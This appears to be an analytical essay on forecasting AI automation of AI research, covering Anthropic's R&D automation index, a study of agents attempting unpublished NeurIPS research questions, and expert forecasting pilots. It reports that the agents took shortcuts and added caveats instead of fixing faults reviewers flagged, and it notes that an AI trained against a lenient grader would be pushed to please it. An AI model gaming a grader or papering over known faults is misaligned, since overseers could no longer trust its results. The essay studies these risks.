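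By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

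Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index eleven days after OpenAI's report. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

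This turns an unscored capability into a percentage that forecasters can extrapolate, but the date they get depends on the growth curve they assume. If Claude's share starts at 1 percent and grows in a straight line, it reaches 90 percent around the end of 2027. If it follows an S-curve through the same two points, it reaches 90 percent in early 2027. Neither projection leads to full automation, because a person still supervises everything at AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would have to find a problem, decide how to address it, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement.

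The index also rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records, including Slack messages. The company's earlier evidence came partly from a poll of its research staff, gentic.news reports, in which the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of this kind, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thinks the case overlooked the possibility that AI speeds up research a lot before automating all of it.

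### How agents did on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They used the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike any it has processed before. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

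Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had planned sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent had scheduled 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers found basic faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

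The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and surveyed the literature. The only technical fault they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how it would go. (One skipped some of the questions.)

| What the coauthors predicted | What happened |
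|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better | Both papers rejected |
| Median 60% chance of smaller findings that would interest the original authors | Some in both projects |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | Both agents took them |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors that the agent couldn't resolve | The agents resolved nearly all errors |

Here the same people forecast two kinds of capability in the same project, which is close to the comparison that the Metaculus tournament and the AI Digest survey couldn't provide. As the scoring view predicts, they underestimated the agents on engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, but were about right on research, where an expert has to judge the result.

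The evidence is thin, though. There were only two projects, and even if each had a 30 percent chance of acceptance, both would fail about half the time. The coauthors gave no probabilities for the error loop, so their error can't be measured. The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

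### Borrowing an error ratio from another target

A forecaster might try to make up for this short record by applying an error ratio from games or competitions. In April 2026 Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2030, as part of an update that the AI Futures Project published on 2 April. The forecast wait was therefore about 4.25 years:

corrected wait = error ratio × 4.25 years

The experts' ratio for Olympiad gold was about 0.4, which gives 1.7 years and a date in late 2027. Simon and Newell's ratio for chess was 3.9, which gives 16.6 years and a date in the early 2040s. The table includes other ratios.

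| Source of the ratio | Error ratio | Corrected wait (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.9 | early 2027 |
| Olympiad gold, experts | 0.4 | 1.7 | late 2027 |
| Chess, 1989 survey | 0.7 | 3.0 | early 2029 |
| No correction | 1 | 4.25 | mid-2030 |
| *AI 2027*, at 65 percent of its pace | 1.5 | 6.5 | late 2032 |
| Chess, Simon and Newell | 3.9 | 16.6 | late 2042 |

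This calculation illustrates how much the answer depends on the choice of reference class, and is not a forecast. Two of the rows are about the same game, but one moves the date earlier and the other moves it later.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The geometric mean of 0.4 and 3.9 is 1.25, which delays the date by only a year, to mid-2031, while the ordinary mean is 2.15, which delays it to 2035. Adding another Olympiad forecast would make the date earlier, and adding another chess forecast from the 1950s would make it later, though neither would add any information about software engineering.

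The ratios also come from other people's mistakes. The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated language models before ChatGPT. Lifland made a similar error in the Hypermind contest, but he has since seen four more years of results. If he has already corrected for it, multiplying his wait by 0.4 corrects for it twice. Simon and Newell had almost no progress in computer chess to extrapolate from, whereas Lifland has several measured trends. Because Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, its ratio of 1.5 is a more natural choice, but that ratio comes from one year of one scenario, and he knew about it when he gave his April median.

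Even the arrival of an Automated Coder may be hard to date. The definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. Two observers could easily date the arrival two years apart. For a forecast wait of 4.25 years, that disagreement alone would change the error ratio by almost 0.5.

### Whether people can turn research into scored tasks

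A common objection to any such transfer is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than research. They are mostly self-contained, they need little background knowledge, and a program can mark them. Becker and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, agents often got the core of a programming task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic check of the core would pass that work, but the project's maintainers would send it back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts a version of the objection, conceding that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

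People keep turning parts of research into scored tasks, and AI then improves at them quickly. RE-Bench scores AI on machine-learning problems, and the AI Digest respondents forecast its 2025 result almost exactly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI scored about 20 percent on CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. The blog Gaugr reports that on an Anthropic test of making code run faster, Claude's best speed-up rose from 3 times to 52 times in less than a year. Kirgis and colleagues list other cases, including one where agents beat the human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model.

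Anthropic has tried to score research judgement, a skill many people would have called impossible to score. It compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one the human had chosen. According to gentic.news' summary, the best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing a project, and the score's accuracy depends on the method for deciding which step was better.

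The agents in the Kirgis study also had AI reviewers. The built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognized good research could serve as the grader in reinforcement learning, and AI might then improve at research as it has at programming. But an AI trained against a lenient grader would have a strong incentive to please it.

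Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much of AI research consists of raising a well-defined number. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. A simple formula shows why the share matters. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Suppose AI makes all the scorable work ten times faster. If half of the work is scorable, research overall speeds up by a factor of 1.8. If 90 percent is scorable, the factor is 5.3. To triple the speed of research, about 74 percent of the work would have to be scorable. This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, and they might shift towards projects that suit AI. But it illustrates a point OpenAI makes about its own figures, that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and hold back the rest.

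The same formula explains some of the gap between measures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR staff finished the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, which was probably much smaller.

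### Which results would change forecasters' minds

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study, published soon after the release of GPT-5, that bears on both the objection and the reply. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had passed various tests by 2027 (METR).

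| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench would tell them little. This seems to favour the objection, but there are two possible reasons for it. One participant wrote that RE-Bench doesn't seem to capture novelty or open-ended planning. Others expected AI to do that well on it anyway, and a result that people already expect can't move them far, whatever it measures. For any event A and test result R,

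P(A given R) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(R)

A superforecaster who gives rapid acceleration an 8 percent chance and is 90 percent sure of the RE-Bench result can raise that forecast to at most 8.9 percent after seeing the result. Someone only 50 percent sure of the result could raise it to 16 percent. The pilot therefore doesn't show that forecasters would ignore every scored test of research, because a score that surprised them might still change their forecasts.

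Superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they imagined AI succeeding at month-long projects, which supports the idea that open-ended work is the better evidence. The experts' median hardly changed. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups, which is true only because the superforecasters would move toward the experts' figure. With eight experts, a stable median could also hide individual changes in opposite directions. METR calls the results suggestive at most.

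The Kirgis study is the closest match so far to the test these forecasters said they would learn from, since the original researchers spent months on the questions that the agents had six days to answer. By the superforecasters' own numbers, the agents' failure should change their forecasts little. Suppose one of them gives AI a 20 percent chance of passing the month-long test by 2027, and gives rapid acceleration an 8 percent chance overall and an 18 percent chance if AI passes. The chance of rapid acceleration after a definite failure is then 5.5 percent. Two rejected papers in mid-2026 are much weaker evidence than a definite failure, so they should lower the estimate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

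The experts would change their minds most if a panel of other experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They would then consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful. Such a panel would need to see work that companies keep private. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own employees.
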